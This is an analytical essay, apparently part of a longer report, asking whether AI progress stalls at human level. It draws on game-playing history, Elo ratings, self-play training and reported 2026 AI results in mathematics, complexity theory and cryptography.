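Scarce feedback matters more for AI because models usually need much more practice than people do. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned from human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed roughly 2,600 times as much. Professionals need far less than 23 years, so the true ratio is even larger.

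A company can generate more practice for a game, but not for every job. The post notes that hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist, because the sessions are private. It also says that skill includes adapting when conditions change, which a system can't do if it needs thousands of examples each time. It argues that bigger models and more data won't solve this, citing as evidence that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific field. The mathematical results of 2026 have since disproved that last claim.

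The comparison with people also leaves out the abilities a new player already has from evolution and years of other experience, such as seeing, planning and reading the instructions. Pretraining gives a model a similar head start, and Abram notes that larger models generally need less data to learn the same thing. The robot experiments with backbones of different sizes also suggest this. Abram also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. By changing the models' design and repeating the data, they have produced models that match GPT-2, which is weak by today's standards.

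Inefficient learning is also less of a handicap when it happens only once. Every human player starts from nothing, whereas a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Copying makes up for slow learning in stable work that many customers need, but it helps much less in jobs where each employer is different and the rules keep changing. In such jobs, a model has to learn while it works. Epoch's board-game tests suggest that models have begun to do this but still gain little from long practice.

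Tsvi sees a more basic problem than the amount of data, which is how language models get their ideas. He thinks children form most of their ideas for themselves, even simple ones like the idea of a chair, and learn the words afterwards, while language models mostly take over ideas that people already have. In his view, a strong mind depends on many algorithms that evolution found through an enormous search and that researchers mostly haven't discovered. Someone at a related debate compared fixing a model's weaknesses one by one to whack-a-mole, with new ones always appearing. Abram answers that developers can fail as often as they like and try again, and that they don't need to fix everything if AI becomes good enough at AI research to help find the missing pieces.

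### Is human level a special point?

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both argued that the human range is narrow compared with what is possible. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, Einstein and the village idiot would be close together, though the gap between them looks huge to us. Human brains all have much the same design and size, and they must fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million of them. Power isn't intelligence, but the comparison shows that machines don't share the biological limits on brains. On this view, AI should pass through the human range quickly and keep improving.

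Critics reply that mice, people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI's uneven record supports this view. GPT-6 Astra is superb at mathematics but failed to insert a plug with a robot arm. Such an AI can't pass human level in every skill at once. But this weakens the case for a general stall as much as the case for a general take-off, because a weakness in one skill would matter only for work that needs it.

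The claim about diminishing returns is different, since it allows AI to become far more intelligent than people and denies that this would achieve much. Chaos gives the clearest example. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast stays useful for:

t = d × log₂(E / e)

Here d is the time in which errors double, E is the largest error the user can accept and e is the error in the initial measurements. If errors double every two days, making the measurements ten times as accurate extends the forecast by less than seven days, and making them a million times as accurate extends it by about 40. Greater intelligence doesn't change the formula. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that some political events are so unpredictable that AI won't forecast them much better than trained humans do.

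An intelligent system doesn't always have to predict far ahead, though. A pilot can't forecast every gust of wind, but lands safely by correcting the plane's course from moment to moment. More intelligence, or faster reactions, can improve this kind of control long after forecasts stop improving.

Experiments impose a similar limit. Suppose that developing a drug takes two years of thinking and three years of trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total from five years to three. AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials now and AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many successful drugs. The most that better choices could achieve is a tenfold gain, because every drug tested would then succeed.

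These limits are real, but none of them is tied to the level of human ability. People may already be near the best possible performance at forecasting elections and far from it at designing proteins. Mathematics needs no experiments, so diminishing returns there would have to come from the difficulty of the problems. In medicine, even a superhuman AI could have to wait years to find out which of its ideas work.

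## What happened where AI reached human level

If AI tends to stall near human level, its progress at a task should slow as it approaches or passes the best people. This can now be checked for some tasks, because AI passed the best people at chess and Go years ago, and in 2026 it proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

### Chess, Go and other early crossings

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the history and future of AI, measured how long machines took to cross the human range. It reports that image classification took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Games took much longer, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020):

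| Game | From beginner to the top of the human range | Further improvement by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | About 11 years |
| Go | More than 30 years | 3 years |
| StarCraft | About 21 years, to high professional level | About 2 years |

Half a century is much longer than Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument suggests AI would take to cross the human range. But progress can be slow without stalling, so to find a stall we need to compare its pace before and after the crossing. We can do this with chess ratings.

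Elo ratings predict results. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882. Chess programs took about 49 years to cover that 2,082-point range, gaining about 42 points a year. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated* (2026) reports that Stockfish, a leading chess program, gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year. Stockfish was already far better than any person in 2013, yet by the rating formula its 2026 version would score 98% against the 2013 version.

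The two rates aren't strictly comparable. The later one counts only better software on a fixed computer, while the earlier one also includes faster hardware, and games between programs may stretch the scale. Still, nothing suggests that progress slowed sharply at human level. These are some of the ratings along the way:

| Game | Before the crossing | Around the crossing | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
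| Chess | Belle, 1983: 2,250 | Deep Blue, 1997: about 2,850 | Stockfish, now: about 3,600 |
| Go | Crazy Stone, 2015: about 1,900 | AlphaGo Lee, 2016: 3,739 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017: 5,185 |

Deep Blue's figure is its performance over six games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts estimates that programs passed the best human players in about 2009 for chess and 2017 for Go, in both cases after the famous matches. That is reasonable, because winning one match doesn't mean a program is reliably better than every human player.

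In Go, progress slowed down, but only well above human level. The best human players were rated at roughly 3,600. DeepMind's AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months before it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and another 1,100 in the ten months after. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, added only about 330 in nine months.

### How self-play gets past human level

AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games at all. Silver and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). A neural network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability, p. It also predicts the result of the game, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations. This search produces better probabilities, π, because looking ahead exposes moves that only seemed good. The program plays both sides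 to the end, records the result, z, and adjusts the network to reduce this loss (leaving out a small term that keeps the network's values from growing too large):

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part improves the network's predictions of who will win. The second shifts the probabilities it gives each move towards those the search found. If the network gave a strong move 10% and the search raised this to 60%, training raises the network's figure towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better guess and can find even better moves.

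A program that trains by playing itself always has an opponent at its own level, neither too strong nor too weak to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Nothing in this process depends on human ability, so there is no reason for improvement to stop at human level.

In mathematics, a proof checker can verify a result as impartially as the rules of Go decide a game. But a program learning mathematics has no opponent that improves at the same rate, so a person or another program has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty.

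### The Riemann hypothesis

AI entered research mathematics quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859, came exactly six months after the Erdős result.

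The hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A formula called the logarithmic integral, Li(x), estimates how many primes lie below x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on its error:

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

Here π(x) is the true number of primes below x, and C is a constant. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. Checking individual cases could never show that the error stays this small forever.

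Riemann's hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. In August, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at proving this. Anthropic reported that the model failed but proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros are on the line, up from 41.6%. That week, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

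Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes his account of how he and Claude found it. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting and steered Claude to a suitable version of the real problem. Claude then proposed many of the decisive steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

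Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. People have rewritten Lean's proof checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to affect the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A checker can't verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to confirm that separately. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the announcement, other Anthropic staff used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it also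 passed outside checks.

Few forecasters expected this. Professional-level forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%, according to Understanding AI. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis 35 days before the announcement.

The proof doesn't settle whether AI can invent wholly new ideas. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many things that people had toyed with but never put together. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio found that Alpöge's proof draws on practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Both look more like extraordinary combinations of human knowledge than wholly new ideas, although Alpöge calls one of his starting ideas new and shocking. People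 may not have been far behind. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of over 900 pages without AI, though thezvi reports that Masullo himself says it has many problems and is far from ready.

### Computer science and cryptography

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and changing the minus sign to a plus gives the permanent, ad + bc. Both have far more terms for larger tables, more than six billion for a 13 × 13 table, but a shortcut makes the determinant easy to calculate. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

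An internal Claude model found Anthropic's 70-page proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI and Anthropic also published Lean versions of their proofs, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

On 24 November OpenAI improved on the fastest known method for multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps for n × n matrices. Since 1969, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.371339, but six improvements after 2010 had reduced it by only 0.0024 in total. OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large as those six combined. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the new method would take roughly a billion steps instead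 of the school method's trillion, although it may involve extra work that makes it useless at ordinary sizes.

OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again themselves, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The November paper adds a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Progress on this exponent has therefore ended, but at a mathematical limit that applies to people and machines alike.

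Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. They had also long believed the exponential time hypothesis, which sets a minimum time for solving certain logic puzzles. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's AI disproved it in October. Training on experts' writing evidently didn't limit these models to what the experts believed.

Results on lattice cryptography followed on 30 November. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some new encryption methods rely on particular points in it being hard to find, even for a quantum computer. An internal Claude model produced four papers with machine-checked proofs, one describing a new attack and three supporting the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*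 (December 2026).

The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the new US encryption standards remain unbroken, though they expect the attack to improve. The papers are a major research advance, but they don't give anyone a way to read encrypted messages.

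### What 372 problems out of 4,000 shows

Famous results can make AI look more reliable than it is, because nobody announces failures. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more informative because the number of problems attempted has also been reported. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems.

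That is a success rate of about 9%. For comparison, METR counts 13 resolved problems between 2019 and 2025 on a list of about 100 by the mathematician Ben Green, or just under 2% a year. If OpenAI's problems were as hard as Green's, the model did about five years of the research community's work in one pass. That estimate is too high, because OpenAI's problems were probably easier on average and its figure includes partial progress. The model made no reported progress on about 91% of the problems, so mathematicians can't yet pick an open problem and expect an answer.

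Checking was less thorough than for the Riemann hypothesis. About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after their release because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026).

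The use of a single prompt suggests that the model needed little human direction for most of these problems. The improved bound on the zeta function's zeros also came from an open-ended request. But Alpöge's choice of approach mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, and people did much of the groundwork for a second Navier–Stokes solution, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released in November. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their project to a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. METR adds that even when a prompt is generic, human expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

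### Has the overall rate of discovery increased?

AI could produce spectacular results without making a field progress faster, if it merely solved problems that people were about to solve. In August 2026, METR therefore looked for changes in the total number of discoveries, whoever made them. Reports of security flaws had increased sharply:

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
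|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Some of these flaws are of low severity, including 22 of cURL's 36. Reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is reported, so the gap may narrow. We also cannot credit AI with the whole increase in reported flaws, since only 1.3% of Microsoft's reports mention AI.

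METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers on a major preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

METR found no clear sign that algorithms were improving faster, although most of the records it examined are easy to check. Stockfish kept gaining points at the usual rate, and AI had contributed only modestly to two contests for training small models as fast as possible. Progress therefore doesn't speed up just because results are easy to check. Perhaps people had spent less on applying AI to these problems, or had already found most of the easy improvements. Stockfish's developers credited a language model in only one code change, so the engine's progress is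 weak evidence of what AI could do there.

METR also used the matrix-multiplication exponent as an example of unchanged progress. Within three months, OpenAI had lowered it to its final value. This shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date, though one result doesn't prove that progress in algorithms has sped up generally. The public record may also lag behind what companies know. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was "virtually certain" in late November that AI companies were holding back major results on cryptography.

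### Persuasion and professional work

AI has passed expert level at persuasion, even though a speech can't be checked automatically the way a proof can. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

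That is hard to reconcile with a ceiling at human level for everything except mathematics, programming and games. But persuasion has an advantage over most work without a right answer, because its effects appear quickly and are easy to count. A company can tell within minutes whether someone has donated. Success at persuasion also doesn't show that the advice is sound.

AI is still worse than good professionals at much other work. Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and models still learn little from long practice at Epoch's board game. Even in programming, METR (2026) reported in March that software maintainers would reject about half of the changes that recent AI agents write and that pass the automatic tests. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle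 to plan a wedding.

### A stall or a lag?

If AI had stalled on work that is hard to verify, its scores there would stay flat while it kept improving at mathematics. Its scores on freelance work rose steeply in 2026, so it seems more likely to be behind but catching up.

The results on these projects don't yet rule out a plateau at human level, because AI hasn't reached that level on them. Two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other on at least half of the projects, so AI's score of 41.3% is below parity. Chess programs also improved for decades before anyone could tell whether they would plateau at the level of the best human players.

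The tasks on which AI has surpassed the best people are also a biased sample. Most have clear rules, quick results and many chances to practise, so AI's smooth progress on them is weak evidence about how it will progress at running a hospital or choosing a research programme. Including persuasion broadens the sample a little. A better test will come once AI does freelance projects as well as a typical professional. If several generations of larger models then fail to improve on that level while AI keeps getting better at mathematics, AI will have plateaued at that kind of work.
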